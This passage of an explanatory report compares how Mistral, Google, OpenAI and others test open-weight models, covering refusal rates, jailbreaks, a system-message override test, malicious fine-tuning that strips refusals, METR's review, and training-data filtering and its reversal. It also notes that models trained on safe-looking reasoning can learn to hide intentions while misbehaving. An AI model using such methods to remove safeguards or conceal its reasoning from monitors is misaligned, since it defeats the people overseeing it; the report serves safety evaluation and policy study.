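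The selected partners were red-teaming Large 4, or trying to make it fail or cause harm so that Mistral could learn from the result. Reduced moderation let them see more of what the model would do for someone who had got past its safeguards. That makes the exercise more relevant to safeguard removal than Google's tests without filters. But Mistral's description does not mention retraining the model for harm, and partners using a version with reduced moderation may not find everything that a determined person could get from the weights.

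Mistral also kept training the model during this period. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported on 29 October that the published version had three more weeks of training, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Early findings from the exercise would therefore have applied to a somewhat weaker model than the one people can now download.

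### How often Large 4 refuses

By the time it published the weights, Mistral described "built-in guardrails" that distinguish defensive security work from malicious requests, a major change from the 2023 model card. Mistral tested Large 4 and several other open-weight models on malicious cyber requests from three published benchmarks, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm.

| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
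|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview version | 95% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

The exact figure for Large 4 is 96.6%, so the model failed to refuse about one request in 29.

The result suggests that Mistral kept refusals of plainly malicious requests high without making the model useless to defenders. But the 96.6% figure applies only to the model as Mistral published it. A copy retrained to stop refusing would keep most of the computer security skill that Mistral spent three weeks strengthening.

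How much this matters depends partly on what attackers could already download. Large 4 scored 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing security flaws, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 57%. Withholding Large 4 would therefore not have kept this level of skill from people willing to use a Chinese model. Both this comparison and Mistral's refusal test cover only computer security, so a deployer can learn nothing from them about requests for help with biological or chemical weapons.

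### The failing grade

Mistral finished last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026, with an F and a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June 2026. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, and each decided how to weight them. The institute averaged their grades.

| Area | Examples of what reviewers considered | Mistral | Google DeepMind |
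|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | F | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, protection from fine-tuning, past incidents | F | C |
| Safety frameworks | How the company identifies, measures and treats severe risks | F | C |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling very advanced AI | F | D |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | F | C- |
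| Information sharing | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments | D- | B- |
| Overall | | F | C |

The institute noted that Mistral had published the full weights of its leading model at the time, Mistral Large 3, with "no tamper-resistant safeguards". It found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for Large 3 in any area it examined, including biological and chemical risk and cybersecurity. The institute gave Mistral a little credit for signing safety commitments, but the company had not published a safety framework, and the institute recommended that it do so. It also criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI.

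Large 3 also refused much less than its competitors. AIR-Bench contains 5,694 requests that a model should decline. Large 3 declined 40% of them, and the next-lowest model declined 77%. If the testers left Mistral's optional safety prompt off, deployers who turn it on might see more refusals. Large 3 also got the worst possible score on a separate test of dangerous virology questions, but this is weak evidence about Mistral in particular, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the same score and Gemini 3.1 Pro did hardly better.

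The overall grade has limits as evidence. The institute relied mainly on public documents and concedes that poor transparency can be hard to distinguish from poor practice. Some indicators have little to do with the danger of a downloaded model, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute also graded each company's flagship model, so Google's C mostly reflects Gemini rather than Gemma.

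The institute sent the survey to all nine companies in April, and five answered. Mistral did not, so the index includes no response from the company to the criticisms.

The grade also predates Large 4. The high refusal rate and the outside red-teaming that Mistral announced in October would probably count in Mistral's favour, but they do not make up for the lack of a safety framework. Mistral has moved its customers to the newer model. Its documentation for Large 3, first published by Mistral (2025), now lists the model as deprecated from 31 October 2026.

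### Who does the work

Google does more than Mistral before release to limit what an unaltered model will say in ordinary use, and gives deployers a filter they can run themselves. Mistral leaves more of the policy to the customer and regards that as a benefit of the product. The contrast is less clear on dangerous capabilities. Google's Gemma 4 report contains no results on these, while Mistral at least gave outsiders a less restricted Large 4 before it published the weights.

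| | Gemma 4 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Account of training data | Brief description of filtering, with no mention of weapons or hacking | Multilingual data in more than 160 languages |
| Safety tests | Five content policies, with no filters running | Refusal of malicious cyber requests |
| Outside testing with fewer safeguards | None in the technical report | Red-teaming by selected partners with reduced moderation |
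| Test of a copy retrained for harm | None in the technical report | None in Mistral's description of the red-teaming |
| Separate filter | ShieldGemma, which deployers can download | Moderation service, launched as an API |

Mistral has said little about its training data before. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* page lists the collection method and properties of Large 3's training data as undisclosed. Deployers can test what such a model refuses, but they can't easily find out what the developer left out of its training data.

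A hospital would probably find Google's package easier to use because it includes a filter that runs on the hospital's own computers. A security team might prefer Mistral's model because it will attempt work that other models decline. Removing the refusals could also have very different consequences for the two models. A copy of Gemma 4 without refusals would fit on a laptop, but Google has not published measurements of the harm it could do. Large 4 would need far more hardware, and Mistral's own scores show that a copy without refusals would be very good at finding flaws in other people's software.

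## OpenAI: assume the refusals will be removed, and test the result

OpenAI retrained its own model to cause harm and measured the result in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Neither Google nor Mistral has described doing this with its own models.

OpenAI admits that it cannot protect or recall a downloaded copy. It therefore argues in the gpt-oss model card that attackers may remove the refusals or train the model for a harmful purpose, so testing the published model covers only its use by people who leave it unaltered. OpenAI had earlier told a US government agency that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", and it quotes that passage in the card as the standard for its own tests.

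### Refusals before and after retraining

OpenAI tested the published models too. When it put harmful requests inside known jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals), gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 98% or 99% of the time. On a harder set of long conversations, the rate ranged from 69% for requests about non-violent wrongdoing to 97% for sexual content involving minors.

Developers had usually offered figures like these as evidence that an open-weight release was safe. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite the reports on the first Gemma and on Llama 3 as examples, and object that such figures describe only the released version. They then removed the refusals from gpt-oss with extra training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly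 0%, and the model kept its ability on a difficult science test.

### The attacker OpenAI simulated

Wallace and colleagues call the whole procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Besides removing refusals, they tried to make the model better at one dangerous subject at a time. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever earned a reward. They ran it on the in-house system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

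OpenAI imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist material and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit is sensible, since anyone who could build such a model would gain much less from downloading gpt-oss. OpenAI altered only a near-final version of the larger model and did not release the altered copies.

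OpenAI took the subjects from its Preparedness Framework, a safety framework that tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could already get. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement because it judged the model too far from High for a little extra training to matter.

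### The biology tests

For the biology version, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to use a web browser while answering specialist questions, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores. It also trained the model further to spot mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task on which OpenAI's first experiments had shown the widest gap between the model and human experts.

OpenAI then compared the altered model with a version of its hosted model o3 that doesn't refuse requests. This version represented what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI also compared the altered model with three Chinese open-weight models that it hadn't retrained: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

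The table gives the main results for biology and, in the last two rows, for cybersecurity.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human experts | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk questions | Answer open questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, about level with the three open models |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below 80%, one point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
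| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an experiment failed, using unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |
| Four SecureBio tests | Answer questions on pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expertise | No single figure | On average similar to o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
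| Professional hacking challenges | Break into deliberately flawed software | Most of them, by OpenAI's estimate | Three points below o3 |
| Simulated networks | Carry out an attack with several linked steps | All of them, by OpenAI's estimate | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

The one-point lead over o3 disappears in the model card, which reports OpenAI's tests of the final release version. In those tests, o3 came first. Several results also have margins of error a few points wide, so the small differences don't mean much.

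The largest change was on the long-form questions. The released model scored about zero because it refused them, while the altered one beat the experts. (OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get answers from the three rival open models.) The released model had mostly been willing to answer the other biology questions, which look harmless. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the lost refusals and the browser. This is somewhat worrying, because neither requires a million-dollar training run, so an attacker with a modest budget could probably get much of the same improvement.

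Even after the extra training, the model struggled to troubleshoot faulty and failed laboratory work. Every model scored below the expert level on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote TroubleshootingBench for OpenAI's study using unpublished procedures from their own laboratories, so a model could neither have memorised the answers nor looked them up. OpenAI also notes that gpt-oss works only with text, which limits its use in laboratory tasks that require looking at something.

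SecureBio added manual red-teaming and longer design tasks to its four tests. It found the altered model generally better than an unaltered DeepSeek R1, but less reliable and less thorough than o3.

### The cybersecurity tests

For the second version, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a browser and a terminal with standard security tools, and OpenAI blocked the sites that carried solutions. OpenAI kept professional-level challenges out of the training data and used them for the final test.

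The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, where the model had to link several steps into one attack, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

The training helped little because the released model had never refused these tasks. The browser didn't help much either. The altered model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and it found useful information only 4% of the time. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools, or gave up too soon on approaches that were working, problems that have little to do with computer security.

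Wallace and colleagues tried other ways of raising the score. Training on a stronger model's successful solutions brought no improvement, and letting the model choose among several possible next steps helped only slightly. They also estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying again. They fitted this formula to the results:

share of challenges solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

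Here p is the estimated chance of success on one attempt. The exponent α accounts for a model often failing repeatedly for the same reason, so that each further attempt adds less than it would if the attempts were independent. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. The number is only a rough guide, since the researchers call the method naive and it uses a single value of p for problems of very different difficulty.

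Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the crime. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, but an attack on a bank's live systems would probably set off an alarm long before then.

### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either subject. Much of the case for that conclusion depends on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both. The altered gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall.

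This left a wide margin in cybersecurity, where o3 was well below the High threshold, but a narrower one in biology. METR, which reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to High, and in July 2025 OpenAI began treating another of its products, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology and chemistry. A modest error in the biology tests could therefore have changed the conclusion.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. It first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out partway through the work. With those two included, no open model consistently led, and on most tests at least one came close to gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier.

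The comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the Chinese models than it was. OpenAI hadn't retrained those models or given them the same tools, so its tests understated what an attacker could do with them. But the researchers warn against relying on comparison alone, since a series of releases could reach High capability in small steps. They say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

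### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before it ran the final experiments. METR published an account of its part in October 2025. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of an altered o4-mini, a smaller hosted model on which OpenAI had tried the method first. The reviewers also questioned the researchers in a one-hour meeting.

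OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These limits would have ruled out any lengthy laboratory trial with people. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
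|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed an earlier version that had overstated performance, and tested every model again |
| Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Show how scores change when the model gets more computing time | Published the results |
| State the attacker's assumed skills, data and budget | Described the attacker in the paper |
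| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version with only the refusals removed |
| Publish clear criteria for High, with reasons | Said it makes a holistic judgement, and kept its thresholds private |

METR counted the first five as done and the last as partly addressed. It counted eight of all 17 as done. OpenAI says that, by its own count, it acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations.

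The disagreement over thresholds is the most serious. After METR raised it again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders can check that the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from High.

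METR noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. The conclusion may therefore have depended heavily on that one test. Reviewers also suggested removing ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed, and added TroubleshootingBench. Both o3 and the altered gpt-oss scored below the experts on the new test as well, so the conclusion no longer depends on ProtocolQA alone.

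METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Was it really the worst case?

The tests can't establish a true worst case, despite the phrase "worst-case" in the paper's title. OpenAI writes in the card that its hacking results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better tools or methods could raise them substantially. The researchers say attackers might build software that divides a task among several AI agents, combine gpt-oss with other models, or collect larger and more varied training data. OpenAI's data, for instance, had no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software.

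OpenAI's best reply is that it used methods few attackers could match, on a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. It expected extra training to bring targeted gains rather than a dramatic change, and in cybersecurity it saw almost no gain. Reviewers had recommended that in every test the model make several attempts and software pick the best. OpenAI tried versions of this in parts of the study and judged that using it everywhere would add little.

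The reply is convincing for a criminal group in 2025, but less so for someone with more money or time. METR gives the example of a biology start-up, possibly with no harmful intent, that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. The study did not cover that case. Wallace and colleagues also concede that further pre-training could restore knowledge that OpenAI filtered out of the training data.

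Attackers can keep the weights and use them with better AI as it becomes available. OpenAI used o3 to write some of its biology training material, and a later attacker could use a much stronger model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, above High. Astra is a hosted model with safeguards, but capable open-weight models could do similar work without them. An attacker with access to those newer models would, however, have little reason to spend a million dollars on gpt-oss. Later AI progress is a bigger problem for treating the gpt-oss results as evidence about later models than for the decision to release gpt-oss.

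Another weakness is that the biology tests didn't involve any novices, although OpenAI defines High by the help a model gives them. The tests measured how well the model answered questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for steps in a dangerous process. A high score wouldn't prove that a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. The tests might also miss some ways a model could help a novice, such as by giving advice over several months.

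Reviewers also asked what would happen if an attacker used a strong closed model for every part of a task it didn't refuse, and an altered open model for the rest. OpenAI declined to calculate this, saying that closed models hardly ever refused its harmless-looking test questions, so the exercise would reveal little about malicious tasks. That is a fair point, but it also means that the tests were unsuited to measuring this fairly obvious way of misusing the model.

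OpenAI tested other dangers less thoroughly. All the main tests for "biological and chemical" risk were about biology. For self-improvement, OpenAI tested a version with its refusals removed but did not train it to get better at the skill. It also did not measure how much harm the altered model could do through fraud, harassment or encouragement of self-harm, and it reported refusal rates on those subjects only for the released model. The study therefore shows only that an altered gpt-oss was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though OpenAI can reasonably say that its framework is for severe harm.

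### What OpenAI leaves to deployers

OpenAI's advice to people who run gpt-oss unaltered resembles Meta's. OpenAI says some companies will need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections built into its hosted products. The model card specifies where the model falls short on its own.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the system message, the text in which a deployer tells the model how to behave, over a user's instructions, but users can override it more easily than with o4-mini. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" after the system message had forbidden it. The attempt failed 78% of the time with the larger gpt-oss model, 64% with the smaller one and 92% with o4-mini. A pharmacy should therefore not rely on a system message that says "never discuss lethal doses". OpenAI suggests that deployers fine-tune the model against the jailbreaks they encounter.

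Deployers also have to deal with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI deliberately did not train this text to look safe, because earlier research had found that a model trained that way can learn to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Leaving the text alone gives deployers a chance to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. But it can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's policies, so in the card OpenAI tells deployers not to show it to users without filtering or summarising it first.

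In October 2025 OpenAI released a guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which it made by fine-tuning both sizes of gpt-oss to classify text. Deployers using Llama Guard start from Meta's list of hazard categories, whereas those using gpt-oss-safeguard write a whole policy in ordinary language and supply it with each message to be checked. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict and an explanation. A games forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and later change it without retraining the model. This reasoning makes checks slower and more expensive than with a small classifier. Like Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard protects only where a deployer chooses to install it.

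### After gpt-oss

OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor to gpt-oss. The nine newest entries on its list of releases, from July to early November 2026, include several GPT models, and OpenAI describes none of them as open-weight. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, from August 2026, still uses gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of a new chip. OpenAI has therefore reported a malicious fine-tuning test for only one open-weight release, of a model much less capable than its best.

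Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, has since used a similar test on a much larger model, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling. It published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling* (2026). Two weeks later, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained how the company had assessed Inkling and a smaller version. The assessment included a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities.

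The company also ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access to the model. FAR.AI checked whether it would give dangerous help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for signs that it might deceive people or sabotage their work. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. All four worked on the model itself, whereas METR had reviewed only OpenAI's method.

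Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The lab calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". It therefore also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. OpenAI had named such factors as a gap in its own study, which measured added risk only by test scores.

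The company's policy is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, and to widen access as defences improve. It might start with a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders. It took this approach with its next model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that people could use and fine-tune the model through Tinker, and that the weights would follow once outside safety testing was complete. A bad result before then could still have stopped the release of the weights.

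It is unclear whether Amazon tested a maliciously retrained copy of Ergo before publishing the model's weights on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) promotes Ergo partly for its skill at long software tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, Ergo scored 46.2%, compared with 13.1% for GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI's previous generation. Poor handling of long tasks and tools was gpt-oss's main weakness in OpenAI's hacking tests. Ergo is much better at such work, so an attacker who retrained it for hacking might gain far more than OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

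## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed how much dangerous knowledge a model can have even if it refuses to share it. Developers can address this earlier by filtering material on dangerous subjects out of the training data, so that a model should have little dangerous knowledge to share if someone removes its refusals.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. This hasn't worked well on models that other people can retrain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo the existing methods. (In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and training adjusts its weights.) The paper quotes an explanation from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around abilities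 that remain in place. A little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper. If a model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it, which requires suitable material as well as computing power.

### How a developer filters the data

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, published a full account of their training-data filter. They wanted a model that knew little about biological threats but was otherwise normal. They used specialist biology that is fairly harmless in itself as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

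The researchers started with 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects. They used an AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, to pick out 6,178 technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. Software then searched about 410 million web documents and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms. This step takes little computing power, and about 92% of the documents passed without needing another check.

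A flagged document may still be harmless, since a news report on a vaccine trial could easily contain two of the terms. The researchers therefore trained a second, much smaller AI model as a classifier, using nearly 200,000 labelled examples. The classifier scored how likely each flagged document was to be about the unwanted subjects, and the researchers dropped those that scored above a chosen threshold.

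Dropping documents leaves a model with less science to learn from. In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the dropped documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved. They then trained each model from scratch. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, but a developer has to get it right before training starts. If the filter turns out to have missed an important source, the only complete remedy is to retrain the model.

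### Missed hazards and lost science

A filter that misses fewer hazardous documents usually throws out more useful ones. In testing, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 42% of the documents it flagged in one test set were harmless, as were 56% in another set that included more ordinary web pages. The list contained terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", which doctors and parents have good reasons to write about.

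Dropping every document flagged by the keyword list removed 8.4% of the main training data. Adding the classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, reduced this to 0.9%. If the classifier was mostly right, the keyword list alone removed about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so they lowered the threshold to about 0.01 for most of their experiments.

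Developers who filtered their training data had reason to worry about the few documents that slipped through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, some of which contained a French phrase or two, and the model picked up basic French. A few sentences about a dangerous technique, scattered through otherwise innocent documents, might teach a model that technique in the same way.

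Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, instead of whole documents. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology. If a biology textbook has a page on treating an infection, their method hides the medical words on that page and leaves the rest of the book alone. For the same loss of medical ability, it reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

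Filtering tokens also worked better on larger models. A developer using unfiltered data could have matched the medical ability of the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Dropping whole documents instead was much less effective, with a figure of about one-thirtieth. These models are tiny compared with the ones companies now publish.

A developer may want some users, such as vaccine researchers, to have access to the dangerous knowledge. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) mention a way to do this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The developer trains the model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small group of weights, then deletes those weights from the public copy. Trusted users can have the complete version.

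### What OpenAI says it removed from gpt-oss

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI writes that, to improve the model's safety, it filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o.

In that passage, OpenAI doesn't claim that gpt-oss lacks the knowledge or that nobody could put it back. It also gives no figures for how much text the filters removed or how much less the model knew as a result. According to the same paragraph, the training data focused on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so the model presumably learned a great deal of related science.

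OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning doesn't show how well the filter worked. The altered gpt-oss performed about as well as rival open models in biology, which doesn't suggest a large gap in its knowledge. But OpenAI didn't test an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, and the browser could have supplied some of what the model hadn't learned in training.

O'Brien and colleagues complained in August 2025 that companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had mentioned filtering without giving precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was or how they judged the result. Companies have a fair reason to withhold some of this, because an attacker could use a list of the removed documents to find dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their own list too. But a company could publish the percentage removed and a pair of test scores without helping attackers.

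Developers of specialised biology models have sometimes been more exact. Maiwald and colleagues give two open-weight examples. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, which learns from proteins, left out a large set of viral proteins.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

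Filtering the training data helps against safeguard removal only if the model doesn't regain the knowledge when someone retrains it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by comparing an unfiltered model with several filtered ones that were otherwise the same. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

The researchers measured the unwanted knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions, which they revised because some could be answered without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set, and three other AI models could answer almost a third of the questions from the answer options alone. The researchers removed those questions from one version of the test. In another, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. Random guessing would score about 25% on either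 version.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Every flagged document dropped | Classifier used in the last phase of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Specialist biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. They still did somewhat better than guessing when they could see the options. Their general ability was about the same as the unfiltered model's, so the filters don't seem to have done much damage outside biology.

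The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been left out. They fine-tuned them on 24,453 papers about the unwanted subjects, going through the collection twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected only by later training. The researchers also tested fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which matters to ordinary deployers. This did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the unwanted subjects, whereas the safeguards added by later training quickly stopped working.

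The defence failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily given a particular scientific abstract, and gave the models the abstracts. The filtered models did well because they could use facts in the prompt that they had not learned in training.

An attacker could do the same by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information by searching doesn't need the model much. This is true of a single fact, but it is less convincing for a novice who has forty papers and needs help understanding and combining them, because a good model does that well.

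A second safeguard, circuit breaking, helped with this problem. This form of later training disrupts how a model processes harmful material, and the models that had it struggled to use the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The researchers also trained models on false documents about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit. The false documents often increased the models' scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the vocabulary.

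### How much retraining is a lot?

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't very much. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, software and skill to run more. They expect the shortage of good training data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers. The public dataset they used cost over $200,000 to create, including its test questions, and it is fairly harmless. An attacker would need data that is actually dangerous and enough expertise to recognise it.

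Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for a full fine-tuning run like the one in "Deep Ignorance" costs about $50, and that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. The second figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the models recover within 10,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues report that their models still resisted fine-tuning at that point. But even ten times as much training would cost only about $500, so if filtering stops attackers, it will be because they can't get the data.

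Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a case where the data are easy to get. They trained protein language models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, and biologists use them to predict how proteins behave. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at handling them but left their other abilities almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. In a test of predicting the effects of mutations, though, most of the drop was in one family of viruses, and scores for some other families hardly changed.

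They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed, and the models recovered almost completely. For the largest model, recovery on the most expensive measure took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Smaller models cost less to restore. Viral sequences are available from public databases, so the attacker in this case wouldn't have to pay experts to write training data.

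Results on text models are also less encouraging than those in "Deep Ignorance". In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one book. Filtering individual tokens raised this to about 230,000.

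They got a much better result by combining the filter with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Starting the suppression later in training often made recovery even harder, but did more damage to other abilities.

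Twenty books are still not much for an attacker to collect. Performance in related science also fell. On biology questions, the largest suppressed model did somewhat worse than the filtered one, which already did worse than the unfiltered one. The general abilities of the suppressed and filtered models changed little.

| Test | Type and largest size of model | Material removed | Effect of retraining |
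|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text, 6.9 billion parameters | Documents related to biological threats | Substantial resistance up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | Text, 1.8 billion | Medical words and passages | About ten times the resistance of an unlearning method |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins, 3 billion | Viral proteins | Almost complete recovery for under $80 |
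| Glarou and Jaggi | Text, 1 billion | Medical documents | Recovery after 0.1 million tokens, or 2.09 million with suppression |

The figures of 100,000 and 305 million tokens are not directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the wording of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer difficult questions. A model can probably learn the style and vocabulary of papers long before it knows enough to answer such questions. Medicine is also a much broader subject than biological threats, so a model has more related material left to build on. Finally, Glarou and Jaggi chose the training settings that let the attacker succeed fastest.

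The question test is more relevant to judging a real release, because an attacker wants answers. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that a different attack might have worked better on their models, and nobody in these studies filtered and then attacked a model close to the size of gpt-oss-120b. The results support filtering as a way to make an attacker's job harder, but not the assumption that a filtered model can never learn what was left out.

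### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used the same approach against hacking in October 2026, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around 3 trillion parameters. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, the phase between pre-training and the final training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

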